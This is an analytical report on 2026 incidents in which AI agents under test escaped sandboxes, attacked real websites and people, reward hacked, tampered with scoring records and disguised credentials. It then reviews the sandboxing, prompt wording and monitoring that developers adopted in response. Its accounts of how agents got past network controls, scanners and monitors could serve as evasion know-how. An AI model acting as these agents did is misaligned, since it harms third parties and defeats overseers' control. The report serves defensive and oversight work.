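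In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them, asked their owners to test and repair them, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. Earlier checks had let these environments into the mix used to train models. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and wrong settings, so the share that taught cheating was probably smaller.

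Anthropic also found cases in which human reviewers dismissed correct flags from its software as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now making flags harder to dismiss and working with the environments' owners to make the flags more accurate. It needs both changes because stricter rules alone would add to the queue of cases waiting for human review.

Other developers are likely to face the same problem of scale. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas, with a shared platform for checking the quality of environments. Covering more subject areas requires reviewers with more kinds of expertise, because a person who understands a hacking task may not notice a loophole in a financial one.

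The summer's incidents led to another pause, in which Anthropic stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a monitor for them, designed to avoid rewarding evasion. By the end of August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments still needed human review.

### What flawed tasks do not explain

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 showed in the PyPI incident and found no single root cause. Milder forms occurred in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. In the most common form, the model recognised a rule and broke it because it expected that the tests would not check for it. The rate did not rise during training for any of the five models that Anthropic examined, and for Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% at the end. These findings don't fit a simple account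 in which flawed tasks reward biased reasoning until it becomes dominant.

The excuse that the surroundings were simulated was much rarer, accompanying reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. Most of these were computer-use tasks whose intended solution was missing because of a fault. In some, the model guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other users' accounts. In another, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox. This behaviour also became less common during training, but remained more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models.

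In these tasks, the model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suspects that models learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. If so, fixing the scoring would not solve the problem, because a model could learn the assumption from tasks without flaws and then apply it to the real internet.

These findings are compatible with the 80-environment experiment, because biased reasoning and cheating are different behaviours. Anthropic still suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to leave their sandboxes more often than others. The search for a cause is limited because the mix of tasks differed between models, and because the mild cases in training may have little to do with the severe one on the real internet.

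What a developer leaves out of training can also affect a model. Anthropic had a few early environments designed to teach restraint. It made ordinary tasks impossible with a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. An accidentally broken task does the reverse, since it rewards the model only for cheating.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic chose the version without them and now considers this a mistake.

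Its later comparison of two versions trained from the same midpoint supports that view. The midpoint averaged 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while the version trained with more alignment environments averaged about 2.8, roughly twice the improvement.

The released version also differed from the other original version in having rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which makes it harder to tell what effect the missing environments had. Those penalties might also make a model less likely to ask whether it has permission, although Anthropic does not report testing this.

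### What exploit-training itself changes

The results so far come mostly from tasks with faulty scoring or missing tools. They do not settle whether practising on exploit tasks with sound scoring makes a model more willing to attack targets outside its scope.

Training on exploits makes a model better at hacking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot attributed this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That may be true of the general data, but someone must have decided to include the security tasks.

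An agent evidently does not need exceptional hacking skill, or a hacking task, to start looking for a way out. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the tasks in the company's exploit test. Yet Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. At OpenAI, the first known attempt to get through the package store came from an agent with a spreadsheet task.

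Training on exploits is still worrying. Anthropic says that hacking evaluations favour agents that persist, probe their surroundings creatively and work around obstacles. Training on similar tasks would reinforce these habits, which could then spread to other work, as the collaboration habit did at OpenAI. The reward for breaking in may also be much more obvious to the model than the scope of the task.

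A model that gets better at exploits becomes more dangerous even if its inclinations stay the same. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in one run out of 1,000. If exploit training raises its chance of success from 10% to 80% and it keeps trying at the same rate, escapes rise from one to eight in every 10,000 runs.

A developer can also use exploit tasks to teach a model to stay within scope while hacking. The scoring could reward an agent for breaking into the assigned machine but give it nothing if it touched any other system. The scoring would need to be very reliable, because an agent that touched another system undetected would still get the reward.

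A controlled experiment could separate the effect of exploit training from that of faulty scoring. A developer could train one copy of a model on exploit tasks with sound scoring, another on the same tasks with faulty scoring, and a third on equally difficult programming tasks unrelated to security. It could then give all three copies ordinary office tasks in which they had an opportunity to exceed their authorization. If the first copy did so more often than the third, exploit training would contribute to the problem even with sound scoring. Comparing the second copy with the first would show how much faulty scoring added.

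### The defensive case and the removal of attack material

The main argument for training models on exploits is that defenders need the same skill as attackers. A large program may contain many flaws, and a working exploit shows which of them an attacker could use. OpenAI advises organisations to have their own AI agents attack their systems continuously, because ordinary software changes can accidentally open new gaps. Anthropic uses its models in this way to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. A model that lacked exploit skill would be a poor tester, and a sandbox it failed to break might still not contain a stronger model.

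This argument is strongest for models whose weights a developer keeps private. The developer can give selected security teams access to the full skill and put filters on the version everyone else uses. A developer can't recall weights after publishing them, and users can remove the model's safeguards or train it further. A developer that publishes weights therefore has more reason to limit the skill itself.

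In October 2026, Moonshot removed security-related material from both the general data and the reinforcement learning used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, with the usual defences switched on. The agent had three attempts to turn each flaw into an exploit that let it run any code it chose.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
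|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the released model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. As Maier notes, this is a modest result for a model that anyone will be able to download. Much of what an agent needs to write an exploit is probably general coding ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

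The cuts look more successful by Moonshot's own standard. According to Constantin, the company did not want to extend what freely available models can do. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's rival open model, but would have scored higher without the cuts. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that the ability to find flaws should spread gradually.

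All four scores come from Moonshot's own test. Outsiders can measure the released model, but they would need the version that kept the security material to repeat the most informative comparison. Attackers can also make more than three attempts, which might narrow the gap, or train the published model on their own attack material.

Removing such material addresses a model's hacking skill but doesn't fix flawed tasks. A model can learn to cheat from a broken spreadsheet task as well as from a hacking one, so Moonshot would still need to find the faults in its other training environments. Moonshot's scores also don't show whether K3.1 Pro is any less likely than K3 to leave a sandbox in search of answers.

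## Sealing the environment and setting limits before a run

Developers cannot yet rely on training to keep an agent within its scope, so testers have to prepare each run as if the agent might try to leave. Before the break-ins of 2026, they often prepared too little. Anthropic admits it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. OpenAI had more layers, but its agents got around them through the package store. Both companies and AISI have since changed how they set up their tests, and in November the Australian government published advice for other organisations.

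### Putting the agent in a virtual machine

A tester first has to choose a type of sandbox. Containers start quickly because they share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, but an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel may be able to take over the whole machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes control of that kernel still has to break out of the simulation to reach the real machine.

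In March 2026 AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how well agents break out of containers. The leading models did far better than their smaller versions, and success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, as it does on hacking tasks. Every successful breakout used a flaw that was already public, so a tester with up-to-date software could have expected to stop them. But in July OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody had published to get through the package store.

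OpenAI's sandboxes at that time were containers inside virtual machines. According to OpenAI, two research agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their container on 9 July. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but the company's network controls blocked the connection. The agent got past these controls only by exploiting the package store, which was a shared service.

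OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, and Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. The main drawback is that virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, which adds up over tens of thousands of runs. The test loses little realism, since the agent can have the same tools and targets in either.

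### Closing the network at two layers

The tester then decides what the sandbox can connect to. Anthropic's rules for outside partners, published on 31 August, start from no internet access. The only outside connection they permit is to the model's API, through which the harness sends text to the model and receives its replies. The API keys stay outside the sandbox so the agent cannot copy them. The restriction on internet access addresses the failure at Irregular, where the machines were online by mistake and Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking out.

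Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that some security specialists think ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking skills. They think testers may need air-gapped environments, which have no connection to any outside network. A developer could build one by putting the model and its targets on the same disconnected machines. An outside tester could do this only if the developer handed over the model's weights, which few developers would do. Without the weights, the closest an outside tester can get is probably an environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API.

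OpenAI's new design has two separate sets of network controls, one around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster of machines. The cluster controls should still work if an agent defeats the sandbox controls. Further controls are meant to keep an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

How much a second layer helps depends on whether agents can communicate. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of getting through either layer. About 100 would get through a single layer, but only about one would get through two independent layers. If the agents share a message board, however, the first ones through the inner layer can tell the others how they did it. All 10,000 can then try the outer layer, and about 100 get out, as if the inner layer did not exist. Real flaws don't follow these odds, because a flaw is either there or not, but the example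 shows why runs need to be kept separate for two layers to protect better than one.

A second layer slows research. Researchers have to get each new connection approved and configured twice, and a mistake in either layer can ruin a batch of runs.

### Removing what the runs share

Agents kept leaving messages in OpenAI's package store after the shared login was removed, because they found another part of the rebuilt store that could hold text. A service can therefore pass messages between runs even if its designers never meant anyone to write to it.

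OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk runs can still reach. The safest replacement is to install everything before the run starts. For the library task, the tester would put the date-handling package in the sandbox and block all of the agent's connections. If the tester cannot predict what an agent will need, they can give each run its own copy of the store and delete it afterwards. Copies take up storage and slow the start of each run. Preinstalling packages makes a run somewhat less realistic, since the agent may fail because an unusual tool is missing rather than because it lacks skill.

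Filtering a connection is harder than removing it. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. The agent worked out which organisation was running it. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. AISI notes that many of its evaluations need outside services, so it cannot cut every connection.

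The open internet is also a shared service. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that during AISI's July test, its GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left where anyone could read it. Neither developer could have prevented this with controls on its own network, because both agents were running at AISI with internet access.

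### Testing the sandbox before the agent does

A sandbox designed to be sealed can still be connected to the internet, so Anthropic's rules call for partners to check the configuration before every evaluation. The simplest check, trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, takes seconds. It would very likely have exposed the open connection at Irregular, since Mythos 5 found it after about 30 actions. A second check by the developer would be worth the small effort, because neither company knew that the machines in the Irregular incidents were online.

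Such a check finds access that was left open, but not flaws that an agent could exploit to break out. To find those flaws, Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test examine the sandbox. The model first reads the configuration and looks for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, so that an agent that escapes the first is still in a sealed environment.

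Using the model under test to probe the sandbox is important because an older model may find no way out simply because it lacks the skill. The gap between large and small models on SandboxEscapeBench suggests this.

A few trial attempts can miss a rare way out, however. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular gap on each attempt, 100 trial attempts have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but an agent would almost certainly find it during an evaluation of 10,000 runs. The tester would need about 3,000 trial attempts for a 95% chance of finding it first. Fewer may be enough if the agent is told to escape, because it will look harder than one that comes across a gap by accident. Anthropic recommends probing at length to catch rare escapes, but it also wants close human supervision throughout, and people cannot watch thousands of attempts. A tester could watch the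 first attempts in person and leave the rest to the second sandbox and a monitor, though this would be less than Anthropic asks for.

Test results also go out of date, because ordinary software changes can open new gaps. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test its research systems regularly. Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations supports the need for regular testing. The company found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox software to reach outside resources, but it did find various configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these mistakes led to a break-in elsewhere, and the company was still correcting them at the end of August.

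Technical checks cannot correct a bad decision. On 7 July AISI published a case study in which it used leading models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Less than three weeks later, its agents began attacking real people over an internet connection that AISI had opened on purpose. Because the connection was deliberate, there would not have been a reason for a search for mistakes to flag it.

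### Confirming that the task can be solved

Agents often look for other routes when the intended one is closed, so Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each challenge can be solved in principle.

A script can check at the start that the target is running and the agent can reach it, but two of Anthropic's agents lost their targets during the run, one after 24 hours. For long runs, the harness should repeat the check and end the run if the target is no longer reachable.

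Developers can also check whether the rules permit the intended solution. A person who knows the solution can compare it with the prompt in a few minutes. This would have revealed the mistake in AISI's instructions, which in some runs prohibited the use of a network that the solution required.

The hardest thing to check is whether a task has a solution. The tester can be sure only by having one, and experts would need a very long time to write a working exploit for every task in a large test. Strictly requiring a known solution would also remove every task that nobody has solved, but Anthropic's phrase "in principle" leaves some room to keep those tasks, ideally with an accepted way for the agent to give up.

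Flawed tasks persist even when a developer tries to fix them. OpenAI says it is difficult to ensure that every problem has its intended solution, because its training runs are very large and the machines are prone to faults and small configuration errors. Training therefore needs a sealed environment as much as hacking tests do.

### Instructions instead of claims

Once the sandbox and the task are ready, the tester writes the prompt. Anthropic wants every prompt to state the targets, the actions the agent may take and the network limits. It also wants those limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

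If an agent reads in its prompt that it has no internet access and then loads a real website, it has to decide whether the prompt is wrong or the website is fake. Mythos 5 decided the website was fake and published a malicious package. An instruction about internet use applies whether the connection is real, simulated or open by accident, so the agent does not have to work out which.

A claim also leaves out what the agent should do if it finds a connection. In Anthropic's tests with Opus 4.7, a prohibition from the operator ended the attacks on the real company entirely, which suggests that this omission can matter a lot. This supports the rule only indirectly, because the experiment added a prohibition and did not compare the two wordings.

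Telling an agent to stay off the internet could backfire, because it hints that the internet may be within reach, and an agent inclined to break rules might try to use it. In a properly sealed sandbox the attempt would fail, which is one more reason to combine the instruction with the sandbox.

A scope statement also has to be complete. According to OpenAI, AISI's July prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. By Anthropic's standard, the prompt was incomplete because it gave the agents little guidance about the millions of other machines they could reach.

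Prompts can also point to real companies by accident, as the one for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did. OpenAI reports a similar case at the same partner, Irregular, where an OpenAI model exploited a real website because the fictional target had the same web address. Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's own data. Anthropic's rules don't mention checking invented names, but testers can avoid the problem by using web addresses with reserved endings, such as ".test", which nobody can register.

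### What a hundredfold drop implies

OpenAI's system prompts for Codex, its coding product, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI's preliminary finding is that attacks on systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold with its production harness and system prompt, which suggests that such instructions can greatly reduce these attacks.

The size of the drop is uncertain. OpenAI writes that the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe the best result rather than the typical one. OpenAI also credits the Codex harness in one passage of its report and the ChatGPT harness in another. A harness may also give an agent fewer tools or permissions, so part of the drop could come from the agent having fewer opportunities to attack rather than showing more restraint.

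Even so, the finding means that a test run without these protections is poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would attack outsiders, because the customer's agent runs under quite different conditions. The test is also far more dangerous than the product and needs much stronger containment. A company that builds its own agent on the same model, with a short prompt, may get behaviour closer to the test than to the product.

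A hundredfold drop in attacks would not make a leaky sandbox safe. If 5% of 20,000 agents attacked outside systems under the research set-up, 1,000 agents would do so. The production harness would reduce that to about ten, but a single agent was enough to start OpenAI's main message board. The system prompt is still worth adding to any test where it does not lower scores on the permitted target.

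### How the four sets of precautions compare

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to limit those permissions, and to use credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke. It emphasises credentials more than most of Anthropic's rules do, rightly, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack collected and reused credentials at almost every stage. The guidance is mainly for senior people who authorise tests, including those at companies that want to use agents in their own cyber defence.

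AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has made the three changes it promised after its incident. It has tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. AISI calls this a first phase and says more remains to be done.

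| Source | Whose tests | Internet access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside partners' hacking tests, and its own | Off by default, with exceptions for some tests | In use since August |
| OpenAI | Its own research and training | None for high-risk work, except through a cached service | Partly in use, partly under construction in August |
| AISI | Its own evaluations | Tighter controls than in July | First phase complete in October |
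| *Securing AI testing environments* | Any organisation that tests AI agents for hacking skill | Limited according to the risks of the test | Advice |

All four say the tester has to secure the environment, whatever the model's inclinations, and call for monitoring and a way to stop a run. Anthropic's rules are the most specific about what happens before the start, down to the wording of the prompt, while OpenAI's plan goes into more detail about the network. These emphases fit their different failures. Anthropic's agents had an open network connection and a misleading prompt, while OpenAI's had a closed connection with a gap in the restrictions.

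The approaches differ most on internet access. Anthropic allows it for pre-release models only after working with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This condition is sensible but hard to meet, because nobody can show that they would reliably detect an attack that no agent has tried yet.

OpenAI bans direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work but allows a cached service where a task needs one. Other research can use the service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case. OpenAI should be especially careful with this exception, because in May agents used a similar service, a package store, to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face. An agent cannot use the new service to change anything outside its environment if the service only returns stored copies of pages. If the service passes requests on to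 live sites, agents could misuse it as they did the package store.

OpenAI's report also somewhat overstates the company's progress. It lists all of these measures under "Changes made", although its descriptions show that many were unfinished. It describes the requirement for virtual machines and the ban on internet access for high-risk work as rules already in force. The limits on outgoing connections from other research, the replacement of shared services and the automated security tests were still in progress on 26 August.

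On 4 August, OpenAI promised only to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, handles their requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and sets expectations for isolating and stopping runs. Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its rules by the end of August, and had resumed outside testing under those rules. It was still writing companion rules for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for other work.

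Common standards will take longer. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI plans to take part. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes shared practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

### The case for controlled internet access

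Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, is among those who think some models need access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes him as saying that testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Security companies have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that dangerous software cannot do damage elsewhere, and deliberately connecting the tests would reverse that practice.

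Lahav's company left its own test environment online by mistake, which is awkward for Lahav but does not refute the argument. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, argues that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not", and that the damage is done. This is a weaker reason, because past damage does little to justify risking more.

Testers can provide most of the realism that Lahav wants without real victims, by using stored copies of public websites, a private version of a code-sharing site and invented companies with working systems. Such an environment is expensive to build, and agents may recognise it as fake, which makes their restraint harder to interpret. It is better for measuring skill, because an exploit that works against a faithful copy would usually work against the original.

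If a tester allows real internet access, the controls need to let an agent read and download but block it from posting, registering accounts or logging in. A list of approved sites is not enough, because programmers use GitHub both to download code and to submit changes, and Mythos 5 attacked a real project there during AISI's test. Blocking these actions would have prevented the most harmful ones in that run, but the test would also have missed any skill that depends on dealing with strangers online.

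### Limits on time, tokens and numbers

Last, the tester decides how long each agent may work and how many may run at once. Neither Anthropic's partner rules nor OpenAI's plan of action sets a maximum. ExploitGym set a limit of two hours, AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens, and OpenAI let some of its agents work for several days.

Budget and time limits probably did more to contain the incidents than their designers expected. The Opus 4.6 agent and the Mythos 5 agents that attacked PyPI and the GitHub project stopped only because they ran out of budget or time.

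A time limit is a crude way to prevent attacks, though. Mythos 5 had settled on its PyPI plan by action 70 of nearly 1,900. OpenAI's agents reached the internet about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that METR examined. Limits short enough to prevent these would have made the tests nearly useless for long tasks. Limits on single runs also do little when the runs are linked, because a new agent can read an old one's notes and continue from there.

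Token limits have a similar trade-off. Success at escaping from containers rises with the token budget, much as success at hacking does, so a cap that makes escape less likely also lowers the score the tester wants to measure. A tester can reduce this problem by using the limit as a checkpoint. The harness pauses the agent after two hours, a person or an automated reviewer checks the transcript, and the agent continues from the same point if it has stayed within scope. The review adds some time but has little other effect on the measurement.

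The number of agents running at once is easier to limit, because a limit affects the schedule more than the result. Suppose a tester wants 10,000 runs of three days each, and a hidden flaw gives every agent a one in 1,000 chance of escaping. If all the runs start together, about ten agents escape. If the tester instead runs batches of 100, 1,000 and 8,900, the whole test takes nine days instead of three. The first two batches produce about one escape on average, with about a 67% chance of at least one. If an agent does escape, the tester can repair the flaw before starting the last 8,900 runs.

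The six extra days are a short delay for a test of this size. But the staged start helps only if the tester reads the early transcripts closely enough to notice an escape, and then holds back the next batch until the cause is clear.

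## Monitoring a run and stopping it

Isolation and limits reduce the number of agents that get out, but developers still have to notice and stop any that do. In July 2026 AISI took about three days to notice what its agents were doing and one hour to stop them. OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for more than 11 days before the alert of 19 July, and its responders took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up monitors that read runs as they happen, and OpenAI has set deadlines for acting on the alerts.

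### What a monitor reads

Anthropic asks its outside partners to monitor an agent's reasoning, actions, and network traffic throughout a run.

An agent's reasoning often gives the earliest sign of a problem, because the agent usually writes out a plan before acting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The agents in the Hugging Face attack stated their intentions unusually clearly. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were trying to tamper with the record of their own work to deceive the automatic scorer. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors and graders read.

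Developers may not be able to count on this openness for long. Based on tests of models before release, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

An agent's actions are harder to fake than its reasoning, but they can be hard to interpret. A network scan would be alarming in the library task but may be a sensible first step in a hacking test.

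Network and login records are useful because they don't depend on the agent's explanation of what it did. The alerts that led OpenAI and AISI to stop their runs in July both came from general security tools of this kind. But traffic tends to look odd only after an agent has already made progress. OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines to catch trouble earlier, and decoys that set off an alarm if an agent touches them.

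### What counts as a violation

Ordinary safety filters don't work as monitors in a hacking test. Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers from its released products on the transcripts of three of its incidents. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic showed them only the agents' actions, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many of them before the agent had reached the internet. The classifiers would have prevented the tests along with the attacks.

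A monitor for such a test therefore has to judge whether the agent is hacking the right target. Anthropic's new classifier looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it, and unexpected internet access. Outside partners must give their monitor the scope of the exercise, and the monitor should treat any departure from that scope as a violation. This works only if the scope is complete. AISI's July instructions did not tell agents to leave real people alone, so a monitor using them would have had no clear rule to enforce when Mythos 5 began writing to strangers.

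Permission to hack can also make a monitor too tolerant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and refuses dangerous ones. The classifier would have refused only 7% of the actions in the transcript of the internal research model that broke into a stranger's machine. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the classifier had instructions not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise.

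OpenAI monitors for a wider range of behaviour, including deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. Breaking through a critical security boundary counts as one of the most severe of these behaviours. In late August, OpenAI was still writing the framework for which behaviours staff must escalate and how they must respond to each.

### Single actions and whole runs

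Many safety controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time and either allow it, block it or ask the user. Suppose the agent in the library task lists the files in its sandbox, opens one, copies some lines into its notes, and an hour later writes a table of dates into the program. A check on each action would probably allow all four, since each is routine in programming. Only a reader who sees the steps together can tell that the agent has copied the answers.

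OpenAI built its whole-run monitor after its long-running model disguised a credential to get past a scanner. In its replay test of the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved and let the model work in them again. The safeguards caught more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. In one of them, the model needlessly started a second coding session with the usual permission checks turned off.

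The replay is encouraging, but it does not give a reliable detection rate because the set was small, the reconstructions were imperfect, and the model does not make the same choices every time. OpenAI also designed the first version of the safeguards to be cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less, so the rate may have changed.

Developers who judge whole runs still need to check single actions, because one action can do the damage. On 11 July, an OpenAI agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and at 04:38 a Hugging Face server returned internal data. If a monitor had raised an alarm at the upload, a person would have had three minutes to respond.

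### Blocking an action before it runs

Anthropic's classifier examines the agent's commands before the harness runs them. If it flags a command as an attempt to probe or escape, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person. That person investigates after the run has stopped, so a slow response does little harm.

When auto mode in Claude Code refuses an action, it tells the agent why and lets it continue. After three refusals in a row, it asks the user what to do. Anthropic tried a limited number of continuations from points where auto mode would have refused an action. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. Anthropic saw only simple variations and believes auto mode would mostly have stopped Mythos 5.

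Ending the run is still much safer when an agent is this persistent. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of escape attempts and the attempts are independent. An agent that can keep trying has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past the classifier in 100 attempts. If the first detected attempt ends the run, the agent has only a 1% chance of escaping, because the classifier would have to miss its first attempt.

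Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample that reveals common faults can easily miss rare ones. Anthropic initially found six bad runs among 141,006, and a review of one run in 20 would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of them.

### From an alert to a pause

OpenAI leaves more of the decision to its staff but gives them a deadline. When a monitor finds something concerning, a system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff who are paged may end the run themselves. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

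Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas before they needed a reason to stop it. In June, the on-call staff confirmed that an alert was real but still let the agents continue. The new rule should prevent this if the alert counts as severe, but a responder could still let a run continue by wrongly judging the alert to be false.

If the notification and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, the agent keeps working for an hour after the monitor spots it. At the pace of Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, that is about 170 steps. Stopping the agents after an hour would have been soon enough to prevent much of the Hugging Face break-in, in which they took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on a production server to administrator access on several clusters. But it would have been far too late to prevent the first leak of credentials.

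The rule does not stop the run if nobody answers the page. In August OpenAI was working on software that would terminate an evaluation if staff did not respond within a short time. OpenAI says its end goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Anthropic's classifier already ends tasks automatically, but only when it detects the behaviour it looks for.

AISI's actions on 28 July show how quickly people can respond when an alert reaches the right team. The staff running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models. AISI had only 122 runs to deal with, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

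A stop command may also fail to end everything an agent has started. In its documentation for developers who receive its safety alerts, OpenAI warns that a registered block does not confirm that execution stopped or that earlier actions were reversed. A command that the agent has already started may keep running after the model stops producing output. Agents can also leave things behind for the next run. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to pass messages.

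To stop runs more quickly and completely, OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt all evaluation runs for a given workload, agent or task. It is also specifying who may pause a run and who must approve a restart. These rules may matter more than the tools, because OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July while agents still had a way out.

The table separates what each organisation had in operation from what it was still building when it last described its practice.

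| Organisation | In operation | Still being built |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late August | Monitors on reasoning and actions; pages at any hour; the 30-minute pause rule | Termination when nobody responds; tools to halt runs by type; levels of severity for escalation |
| Anthropic, August and September | A classifier that blocks, ends and alerts in internal hacking tests; a modified version in training; later review of nearly all internal agent use | An updated classifier for some training environments; later review that biased reasoning cannot easily mislead; controls against staff running agents with weaker protections by accident |
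| AISI, October | Real-time monitoring of evaluations | Later phases of its security work |

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement applies whenever they use tools. According to AINews, the company had already used GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents and thought that similar monitoring should become standard practice across the industry. But it had not extended this monitoring to the ExploitGym evaluations.

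### Tests on past incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested their monitors on records of the summer's incidents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach. The monitoring would have paged staff by 10 July at the latest. Even a slow response could then have prevented the breach if the responders had recognised the alert as real and stopped all the agents.

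Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on three of its four incidents.

| Monitor | Mythos 5, malicious package | Opus 4.7, real company | Research model, stranger's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers from released products | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | Refused 66% of actions | Refused 55% | Refused 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged, but only because of the model's own reasoning |

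The offline monitor reviews transcripts after the fact. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, followed by a second filter. Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the three. The agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and on that basis the monitor treated the attack as permitted. When researchers removed the agent's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

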